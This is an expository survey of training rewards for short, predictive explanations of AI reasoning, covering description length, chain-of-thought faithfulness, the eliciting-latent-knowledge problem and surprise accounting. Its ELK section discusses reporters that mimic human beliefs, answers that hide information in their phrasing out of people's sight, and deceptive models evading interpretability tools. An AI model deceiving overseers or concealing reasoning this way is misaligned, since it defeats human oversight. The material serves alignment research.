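# Rewarding short, predictive explanations to make AI reasoning understandable

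## Description length, and what counts as understandable reasoning

A language model is a program that continues a text by giving a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*) and picking one. Models that solve hard problems in mathematics or programming usually write out their working at length before they answer. A person can check such a model by reading its working, but only if the working is readable and related to the answer. One proposal for getting both is to reward the model during training for short explanations that let a reader predict data about the world, the model's answer, or its internal state. The proposal comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which ranks theories by how compactly they let someone write down the data.

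### How a reward changes what a model writes

The text a language model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Reinforcement learning alters that text by trial and scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a typical procedure. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer. A fixed rule rewarded correct answers. The training program then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, and the correct attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The program then adjusted the model to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy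 on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek's scoring also rewarded putting the reasoning between the right markers, with the same weight as the reward for correct answers. Nothing else in the score depended on how the chain of thought read. The chains grew longer throughout training, and some mixed English with Chinese. For the next version of the model, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly worse at its tasks. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) gives a general explanation for the growth in length. It proves, for a simplified model of the process, that a reward for correct answers alone never gives a reason to stop writing. Any pressure towards brevity therefore has to come from a separate term, which needs a unit of length.

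### Codes and bits

A code gives each possible message its own string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, and each digit is one bit. The useful codes here are *prefix codes*, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each codeword ends without commas between them. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three messages a, b and c with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. The string 01011 can then only be read as a, b, c.

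A prefix code can have only a limited number of short codewords, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all the messages can be at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so shortening the codeword for b would require a longer one for a or c. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so codes and probability distributions are interchangeable, and **a message of probability p has a codeword of −log2 p bits**. A message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and a one-in-a-million message takes about 20. If the messages do occur with those probabilities, no other code has a shorter average length. A language model gives a probability to every text, so it can also serve as a code for text.

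Most data cannot be shortened at all. Under any code chosen in advance, fewer than one in a million sequences of coin tosses will shrink by more than 20 bits. But anyone who has already seen a sequence can devise a code that shortens it to the single digit 1, so compression is evidence of a pattern only if the sender and receiver agreed on the code before the sender saw the data.

### The two-part code

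Grünwald illustrates the link between patterns and compression with a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Writing out every time in full is wasteful. It is cheaper to state the law of falling bodies once, then the heights, then the small differences between the measured times and the predicted ones. This is a *two-part code*: a message that first states a hypothesis H and then the data D given that hypothesis. Its length is

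L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log2 P(D|H).

In 1978, the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle (MDL), which is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when encoded using it. A more detailed hypothesis takes longer to describe but, if the detail is worth having, shortens the description of the data.

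Suppose a sender wants to report which of 100 seeds germinated. Giving a yes or no for each seed takes 100 bits. A short rule about soil and position takes 20 bits to state and is wrong about 5 seeds, while a long rule takes 60 bits and is wrong about none. To correct the short rule, the sender states how many exceptions there are (a number from 0 to 100, so log2 101 = 6.7 bits) and then which seeds they are. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 seeds from 100, so identifying the right 5 takes 26.2 bits. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 seeds, with the short rule still wrong about one seed in twenty.

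| Observations | Rule | Stating the rule | Number of exceptions | Which ones | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | short, 5 exceptions | 20 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 53 |
| 100 | long, no exceptions | 60 | 6.7 | 0 | 67 |
| 1,000 | short, 50 exceptions | 20 | 10.0 | 282.3 | 312 |
| 1,000 | long, no exceptions | 60 | 10.0 | 0 | 70 |

With 100 observations, the short rule makes the total message 14 bits shorter than the long rule does, but with 1,000 the long rule makes it 242 bits shorter. The two are equal at roughly 150 observations. The sender transmits a rule once but has to transmit exceptions as long as they keep turning up, so as data accumulates, extra detail in the rule eventually saves more bits than it adds. Grünwald accordingly defends MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data and denies that it assumes simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

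MDL is nevertheless closely related to Bayesian statistics, which assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it on the data. Reading code lengths as probabilities turns L(H) into a prior of 2^(−L(H)). This is a *simplicity prior*, a distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Before any seeds sprout, the short rule is 2^40 times as probable as the long one, or about a trillion times. After 100 seeds it is only about 14,600 times as probable, and after 1,000 the long rule is overwhelmingly more probable. Minimising L(H) + L(D|H) is the same as picking the hypothesis with the highest probability after the update, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* shows by taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule. MDL is broader than this, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats Bayesian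 model comparison as one of several ways to carry it out.

Statisticians have largely moved beyond the two-part code, which Grünwald calls "crude" because a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, with little to guide the choice of code. Newer methods encode the data without stating a hypothesis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the sender and the receiver each train an identical neural network on the data sent so far and use it to encode the next batch, so the sender never has to describe the network. This is efficient, but it leaves a person nothing to read. A reward for explanations has to keep the two-part code, because the first part is the explanation.

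### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

The most general language for stating hypotheses is a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. Ten thousand digits that repeat 0001 have low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. Ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about ten thousand bits. Changing the programming language shifts these values by at most a constant, which matters little for very long sequences but can matter a lot for short ones.

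No program can compute this quantity for every sequence. Suppose one could. Then a second program, which might be only a few thousand bits long, could use it to check all sequences in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that sequence, which is a contradiction. In practice, people therefore either restrict the description language enough to search it, or measure the descriptions they have and accept that shorter ones may exist. A training reward has to do the latter. It can penalize a model for the length of the explanation it wrote, but the length of the shortest adequate explanation is unknown.

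Even a perfect search for the shortest rule would not always find the right one. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that always chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. If an intermediate result happens to equal the final answer in every training example, "copy that result" fits them all and is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, but it fails when the two differ. A short explanation that predicts every tested case may therefore still be wrong on untested ones.

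### Length penalties and description-length rewards

Trainers who want less text usually add a *length penalty*, a term that lowers the reward for each token the model writes. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard form as R − β × (number of tokens), where R is the ordinary reward and β is a coefficient the trainer chooses. The penalty per token is the same for an indispensable step in a proof as for a restatement of the question.

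A *description-length reward* pays for how much an explanation helps prediction, minus the bits needed to state it. It requires a *decoder*, the model or person that receives the explanation E and must predict a target T from it. A simple version is

reward = [log2 p(T|E) − log2 p(T)] − L(E).

The bracket is the number of bits the explanation saves in encoding the target. If the decoder gave the target a probability of 1/1,024 before reading the explanation and 1/2 afterwards, the target takes 1 bit to encode instead of 10, so the explanation reduces the total length only if it takes fewer than 9 bits to state. An explanation of something the decoder could already predict saves nothing and adds its own length.

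Trainers already use the predictive half of this formula. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines rewards that score a chain of thought by the log-probability the model then gives to a reference answer, with the model acting as its own decoder. When a model almost never reaches the right answer, a reward equal to the plain probability is close to zero for every attempt, and the model learns nothing. The log-probability still separates better attempts from worse ones.

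A description-length reward differs from a length penalty in how it measures the length of an explanation. If a language model supplies the code, the word "of" after "in spite" takes a small fraction of a bit, while an unexpected surname may take 15 bits or more. A length penalty counts the two equally. The formulas coincide when R is the log-probability of the target and the code gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token then needs log2 100,000, or 16.6 bits, and β is 16.6. In that case, a length penalty is a description-length reward whose code ignores how predictable each token is. The choice of code can determine which explanation gets the highest reward.

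### Legibility, coverage, faithfulness and brevity

Neither formula contains a term for whether a person understands the text. "Understandable" also covers several properties that can come apart.

*Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text as written, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Both terms come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that scores them separately. A confused or mistaken chain of thought is still legible if the reader can follow it. A chain in a language the reader does not know can have full coverage if a translation would reveal every step. *Faithfulness* is whether the text states what produced the answer, and *brevity* is how short the text is, in tokens or bits.

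Each of the four properties can occur without the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model is asked, "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" This exact puzzle appeared many times in its training data, and the model recalls the answer, 11:05, without doing any arithmetic. Each of the following chains of thought has one of the properties and lacks the other three.

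| Property | Chain of thought | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | "This is a question about time, so I should be careful. The train sets off, it travels for a while, and then it arrives. I have weighed both numbers against each other and the answer is 11:05." | There is no working, the weighing never took place, and the text is long. |
| Coverage | "Avar-sbegl cyhf fvkgl zvahgrf vf gra-sbegl. Gra-sbegl cyhf gjragl-svir zvahgrf vf svir cnfg ryrira." (the same two sentences follow twice more) | Shifting each letter 13 places reveals the full sum, but a reader cannot follow it as written, the model never did it, and it appears three times. |
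| Faithfulness | "Seen-this, old page, the eleven-five sits up whole, no sums went, whole again the page, seen-this, up it comes, the five and the eleven, no sums, old page." | The source of the answer is there, in garbled form and at length, with no steps a reader could use. |
| Brevity | "Zeta-fold, ergo 11:05." | It is nonsense, contains no steps and names an operation the model did not perform. |

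Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish, because the reader cannot see the computation that the text is meant to describe. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into conditions. Altering a stated step should alter the conclusion. The conclusion should come from the stated steps, not from an unstated source such as a hint in the question. The text should disclose every cause that mattered. The paper also requires, less strictly, that the steps be sound, since a model can accurately report bad reasoning.

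One of their cases is an explanation that lacks only faithfulness. Researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That account is clear and short and would lead any reader to 95, but it leaves out part of how the model got the answer. In another case, a chain of thought gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value of 13 with no sign of a correction. A reader who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, although the model got the right one.

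It is also hard to tell from readable text which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) restarted a model from successive points in its own chain of thought, 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two remarks about a possible error looked almost interchangeable. One didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the other, which led the model to a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to pick out such steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. The same difficulty arises when shortening a chain of thought by deleting steps that look idle.

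Short reasoning can also be wasteful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) calls reasoning efficient when the model's dependence on earlier steps is concentrated in steps that lead to the answer. A short chain can be inefficient because much of that dependence is on a detour, and a longer chain can be efficient even with a side remark, if the remark has almost no connection to the rest.

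In one set of experiments, faithfulness and legibility tended to move together during training. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised average legibility by 1.5 points over the starting model, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1. These shifts are small and were graded by another language model, so they are weak evidence about human readers.

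A description-length reward measures how well a decoder predicts. The nearest established term is *monitorability*, how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that success at this kind of task need not depend on the chain of thought. Their monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. The log2 p(T) term in the reward is meant to correct for this by subtracting whatever the decoder could have predicted without the explanation.

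## The proposals and the case for them

The idea of training AI systems on the length of an explanation dates back at least to 2022, when the researcher Neel Nanda collected arguments for studying the internal workings of neural networks in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. One entry, credited to Tao Lin, is a proposal to use the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour as a training loss, a score that training reduces. The explanation would be an account of the network's computation, not text that the network writes. The entry is one sentence long and includes no algorithm or experiment. Lin intended it for a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

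### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences using a *predictor*, which takes in camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show. People approve a plan if the predicted video ends with the diamond in place. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks fine, but the predictor could not have produced it without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to get that information out.

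An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Trainers can grade it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool people, and nobody can grade the answers in those cases, so training needs some criterion besides the answers to favour the translator.

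Explanation length might distinguish the translator from other successful reporters, according to an argument one reader sketched in the discussion of Nanda's list. The translator works by finding the predictor's concept of, say, the diamond's location and outputting it. Any other successful reporter must find the same concept and then do something further with it, so the explanation of why it works must be longer, since it includes the translator's explanation plus the extra step.

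The weak step is the claim that every successful reporter uses the concept. The human simulator needs the video and a model of people to work out what a viewer would believe. It needs the diamond's true location only if that helps predict the viewer's belief, and the location doesn't help when a screen hides the theft. The simulator's explanation therefore need not contain the translator's, and could be shorter.

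### Complexity penalties and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues had already examined a penalty on the complexity of the reporter itself. Such a penalty could favor the translator, which needs something like a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, over the simulator, which needs a complete model of how people reason about the world. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents a room as a set of solid objects, a rule for counting the people in it may be fairly short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer at each step down. If the simulator takes a million bits to specify, a penalty on bits would select a translator of 200,000 bits and reject an equally honest one of 5 million.

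Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation time. The simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the scene to answer a single question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The penalty fails if the training questions are easy for the simulator, because its running time is then fixed while the translator's increases as the predictor grows. They could not rule out a set of questions hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

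Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. They used these counterexamples to show that a complexity penalty does not guarantee the right reporter, but did not try to determine how often it would select the wrong one in practice.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that published the report, then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, some entrants suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer many questions but no longer revealed what the video would show. The counterexample is a compressor that runs a human simulator internally and keeps only the information that affects the simulated answers. This compressor copies people's mistakes, yet it compresses better than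 any method that supports honest translation because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people. It was unclear whether such a compressor could run in a reasonable time.

Another group of entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that helped a second AI guess the predictor's internal activity. This is close to the predictive half of a description-length reward, with the second AI as the decoder. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides information in its phrasing, where the second AI can find it but a person would see only an ordinary answer.

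Nanda worried more generally that training on any interpretability tool might break it. If the tool plays no part in training, a deceptive model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to the tool, which may therefore catch it. Others who discussed the list disagreed. They argued that a skilled deceiver might defeat the tool, but that training would have to produce a clumsy deceiver first, and the tool could steer training away from deception at that stage.

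### Why a short program is not a short explanation

One reader of Nanda's list asked whether Lin's proposal was just a simplicity prior. If a reporter's explanation is its own code, the proposal is a simplicity prior, and the counterexample about large predictors still applies. Another reader replied that code reproduces a behaviour without explaining it, and that the code and the explanation can differ greatly in length.

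Code golf, the sport of writing programs in as few characters as possible, produces many short programs that need long explanations. For a positive whole number x, the test (x & (x − 1)) == 0 is true only when x is a power of two. The symbol & compares two numbers in binary and keeps only the 1s they share. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, and subtracting one turns that 1 into a 0 and every digit after it into a 1. For example, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, so they share no 1s and the result is 0. Subtracting one from any other positive number leaves its leading 1 in place, so 12, which is 1100, and 11, which is 1011, share their first digit.

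The difference is larger for a hash function, which scrambles a text into a string of fixed length. A few lines of code can compute the hash of the first 2,000 primes under the standard function SHA-512. But probably the only way to explain why the result is that string is to follow the whole computation, which takes 6,640 rounds of scrambling if the primes are written in decimal with commas between them. The axioms of arithmetic are a less extreme case. They are short and determine how often primes occur, but explaining that frequency takes a proof, which has to include the axioms and much more.

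Explanations can also be much shorter than the computation they explain. A proof that a loop works correctly is as short for a million repetitions as for ten, because it only has to show that each repetition preserves some property. If one input almost always decides the output of a complicated circuit, a sentence pointing this out explains nearly everything the circuit does.

Explanation length is therefore a different quantity from program length or running time, and Lin's proposal needs a way to measure it. A trainer can count the characters in a program, but must decide what a complete reason contains before counting the bits in it.

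### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center later proposed such a measure in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which begins with an experiment in which Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small neural network. Checking every possible input gave the best bound but required a very long proof. The shortest proof showed only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure were shorter for a given bound, so a shorter proof was a sign of better understanding.

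The center does not expect proofs to work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. It prefers *heuristic explanations*, which assume there are no patterns beyond those already pointed out and give a best guess on that basis. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, which can be revised if someone finds a pattern.

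*Surprise accounting* measures how good a heuristic explanation is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The sum has the same form as the two-part code. The first term measures, in bits, the features of the explanation that had to hold for no apparent reason, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the behaviour once the explanation is known.

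The center's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two trees of AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each combination, so each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

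The explanation starts with the final gate, an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output then carries −log2 0.75, or 0.415 bits, and the 256 outputs carry 106.25 bits in total.

The second pattern is in the NOT gates. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching wires. In the 8 pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. In each of the other 7, both wires have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%.

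The third pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. There are 7 such pairs, so this adds 7 bits. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, since "not (p and q)" is equivalent to "(not p) or (not q)". One half is therefore always TRUE, and so is the final OR.

| Patterns in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
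|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR gate, NOT gates, and AND/OR pairs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A better explanation is unlikely, because the circuit's designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation. A random circuit of the same shape would have all 23 of these features about once in 8.4 million draws, a probability of 2^-23, or 23 bits. The pattern of NOT gates, in the middle of the table, saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself, but the next pattern could not save 84 bits without it. A reward that scored each step of an explanation as it arrived would therefore give almost no credit for this necessary step.

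Surprise accounting has a similar formula to MDL, but it measures how well an explanation accounts for why a particular circuit behaves as it does. Given the 256 outputs as data, MDL would choose the hypothesis "always TRUE", which is very short and makes no errors. A description-length reward with those outputs as its target would also be high for this hypothesis, even though it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves that way. Surprise accounting gives the hypothesis no credit, because it only restates the 256-bit coincidence.

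The number of bits needed to specify each part of the circuit depends on assumptions about what else the circuit could have been. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but 4 bits if the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates. For a large neural network, there is no agreed list of alternatives.

The method also covers networks that have memorised facts. For these, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless some account of how the network generalises has a lower total surprise. The center planned to write explanations with adjustable parameters and tune them to minimise total surprise while the network was training. This would automatically improve the explanation, whereas Lin's loss would change the network being explained.

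The plan has not yet produced a working system. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 update from the Alignment Research Center, still presents "certain types of compression" as the best way to communicate a network's structure, but it acknowledges that the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

### A compressed model of the world

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes explaining the world rather than a network. A process would compress a large and varied body of data into a *world-model*, a description in symbols that people can read. People could use this description to work out solutions to hard scientific problems, including how to make AI safe. Ruthenis compares interpreting it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

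Ruthenis's case for expecting a readable result starts from how people understand complicated things. Working memory is small, so they divide a body into organs and an economy into firms, understand each part, and then understand the whole in terms of the parts. Since this works, Ruthenis argues, the world must really have a structure that can be learned in simple steps. The shortest description of the data would use the same structure. It would state once, at the level above, whatever the parts of a system have in common.

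A neural network might contain this structure too, but nobody knows how to decode it. Ruthenis would therefore measure the length of the description in a language that people already read, such as Python. If Python turned out to be a poor language for describing the world, the compressor could define a better one, but the definition would have to be written in Python and would count toward the total length. The shortest definition should then be a chain of small steps from familiar terms to unfamiliar ones, which a person could follow. Hiding a neural network in the description would make it much longer, because every parameter adds to the length. A billion 16-bit parameters would add 2 gigabytes.

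That penalty excludes the network only if a readable description of less than 2 gigabytes predicts the data equally well. Whether one exists depends on the world, and Ruthenis cites how often human understanding succeeds as evidence that it does. The plan also needs short Python programs to be readable, and probably no language keeps all short descriptions readable. Ruthenis expects some code golf (code shortened at the expense of readability) in the output and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with it. The agenda reports good theoretical progress on learning abstractions from data whose structure is fixed, but only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into sets with a fixed structure.

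### Understanding as predictive compression

All of these proposals assume that a description which compresses something also helps people to understand it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up the idea as "comprehension is compression". Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) defends it philosophically, arguing that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a compact representation, and a way of using it, that together generate useful information about the phenomenon.

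Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend a weaker connection between understanding and compression. In their view, understanding a subject means having a mental model that captures how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and people don't need to store what they can predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward progress in compression relies on the same link. Understanding therefore makes compression possible, but data can also be compressed without it. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words. Kepler's laws describe a pattern in the planets' motion, so they can be used to predict where Venus will be next month. The abbreviations would rely on a pattern in the notation and could not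 be used this way.

A reward for compressing a fixed set of records could therefore favor a stenographer's shorthand as readily as Kepler's laws. Asking for predictions about planets at times the records do not cover would distinguish the two.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people value such concise theories, even though a mind working alone could manage with untidier ones. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, and they often find out by asking for an explanation. Experts have to show their understanding in a short conversation, and teachers have to pass theirs on to students. These social demands favour a few general principles. A system under pressure only to predict accurately doesn't need such principles, so it will probably end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", in which an accurate model is too complicated to communicate. They place many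 neural networks in this category.

This is perhaps the best general argument for a description-length reward, because the reward makes a model do what a human expert has to do. Queloz and Beckmann argue that an explanation succeeds when the person who receives it forms a model that makes the target less surprising, which is close to the reward's formula. However, their argument is about people explaining things to people. If the decoder is another neural network, the explanation still has to be short, but nothing requires it to be understandable to humans.

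They also describe a case in which shortening the rules makes the reasoning harder. Logicians usually use several connectives, including "and", "or" and "not", but the Sheffer stroke can replace them all. It is written ↑, and A ↑ B means "A and B are not both true". Jean Nicod used it to reduce the axioms of propositional logic to one. But "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" becomes even longer. Measuring total description length can penalize this, but only if the target includes enough ordinary reasoning for the length added to the statements to exceed the length saved on the rules.

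### The human evidence

The best-known experimental support comes from the psychologist Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), which tested whether people find it harder to learn categories that take longer to describe. The categories were imaginary species of amoeba that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size or shading of their nuclei. Feldman measured a category's complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for membership, counting each mention of a feature and ignoring the connectives. For example, "large" has length 1, and "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has length 4.

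Participants saw every possible amoeba on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of the species in one group and the rest in another, but they did not see the formulas. They then saw the amoebas one at a time in random order and had to say whether each was a member. Across six experiments, 215 people learned 41 types of category.

Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. It was higher when a category had fewer members than non-members, as if people found a short list of members easier to learn than a short list of exceptions. Together, these two effects accounted for about half of the variation in difficulty. Feldman attributed the rest, which was larger for categories with four features, to unknown strategies and processing factors.

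Feldman also reported that formula length exactly predicted the order of difficulty in a classic 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues, which compared six types of category. People found the second type easier than the third, fourth and fifth, which were about equally hard. Feldman's lengths for the six were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, but the approximate methods used to find the formulas missed some shorter ones. The third type can be described by "(c and not b) or (not a and not c)", which has length 4, the same as the second type's formula, although people found the third harder. The fourth has a formula of length 5. With these corrections, harder types still generally have longer formulas, but length no longer predicts the order exactly.

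*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* notes that the lengths also depend on which connectives the formulas may use. Feldman allowed "and", "or" and "not". The sixth category, the hardest, contains the objects with an even number of the three features. Its formula has length 10 in Feldman's language, but allowing "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) reduces the length to 3, which would place the category among the simplest. The experiment therefore supports a link between difficulty and length in one particular language, which happens to suit people fairly well.

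For a training reward, the more serious limitation is that nobody in Feldman's experiment read an explanation. People learned categories from examples, and they learned a category more easily when its shortest formula was shorter. A description-length reward instead gives a higher score to the shorter of two explanations of the same thing. The experiment did not test whether people understand a rule better when it is stated in fewer bits, and the code-golf and Sheffer-stroke examples suggest that sometimes they do not. Feldman's result is better evidence that people can learn a theory that has a short description than that they can follow the shortest statement of it.

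Most other studies of this kind also use categories with a single shortest rule, according to *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, so they cannot show how people choose between competing explanations. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the experiment, Chater (2000) called Feldman's finding important but limited to a restricted domain, and asked how far it would generalise.

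Later work extended it to some other simple patterns. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that an MDL theory accounted well for how people learned regular and irregular categories in two dimensions. *The language of geometry* tested people's memory for sequences of positions in space and measured each sequence by the shortest expression that could generate it in a small geometrical language. Among educated adults, this length predicted the average error rate very well. The conclusions were similar for young children and for the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, using a language with fewer instructions. The code that best predicts what people find difficult may therefore differ between groups of readers.

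## Choosing what the explanation must predict

To turn these proposals into a training reward, a trainer has to decide what the explanation should help to predict, and who or what will make the prediction. The general form of the reward is

reward = log2 p(T | X, E) − λ × L(E).

As before, T is the target, E is the explanation and L(E) is its length in bits. X is any other input the decoder receives, such as the question, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per bit, which the trainer sets. The first term is 0 if the decoder gives the target probability 1, and negative otherwise. At λ = 1, maximising the reward minimises the length of the two-part code. At λ = 0, the reward does not penalise the explanation's length.

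The earlier version of the reward also subtracted log2 p(T | X), which measures how well the decoder could predict the target without the explanation. If every attempt at a question has the same target, the subtraction doesn't affect training, because it changes all the rewards equally and training only compares attempts with one another. It does matter when the target is the model's own answer, which varies between attempts.

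### When an explanation pays for itself

Suppose an explanation raises the decoder's probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The answer then takes 0.32 bits to encode instead of 2.32, a saving of 2 bits. If the explanation is 28 bits long and λ is 1, the total saving exceeds the explanation's length only when it is used in more than 14 such cases. Over 100 cases, it saves 200 bits, or 172 after subtracting its length.

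An explanation can save at most 2.32 bits on a single case here, by making the decoder certain. Almost no text is that short. At 16.6 bits per token, even 28 bits is less than two tokens. A reward for answering one multiple-choice question would therefore teach a model to write nothing if it subtracted the explanation's full length in bits.

The full reward favours explanations that apply to many cases. For a question about a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, a model could write "9:40 plus 1 hour 25 is 11:05", which helps with that question only. It could also write "add the hours and the minutes separately, then carry every 60 minutes into the hours", which helps with every timetable question, so the penalty for its length can be spread over thousands of cases. This suits someone who wants a theory, but is worse for someone who wants to check one particular answer, because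 the reward discourages including the working for that answer.

Trainers can keep one-off reasoning by lowering λ, the penalty per bit of explanation. At λ = 1/14, the penalty on the 28-bit explanation is 2 bits, which equals what it saves on a single case. Setting λ to 1/N has the same effect as assuming that N cases will share each explanation. One-off reasoning can also be worthwhile at λ = 1 if the target is long. A page of program code may take hundreds of bits to encode, and a short plan could save more bits than it uses.

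### Who has to make the prediction

The probability in the reward comes from a particular decoder, so changing the decoder can change which explanations score highest. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters when the final readers are people. Each reader decided whether a person or an AI had written a social-media post. A language model gave hints about what to look for but did not say who had written the post.

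People are too slow to score explanations during training. Collecting 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers took four months, and the training run needed scores for roughly 27,000 new sets of hints. The researchers therefore used the volunteers' decisions to train a simulated reader, which estimated how likely people were to judge a post correctly after seeing a set of hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6, the model that wrote the hints, with a reward very close to the general formula. The reward was the logarithm of the simulated reader's probability of being right, minus 0.001 for each token, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour.

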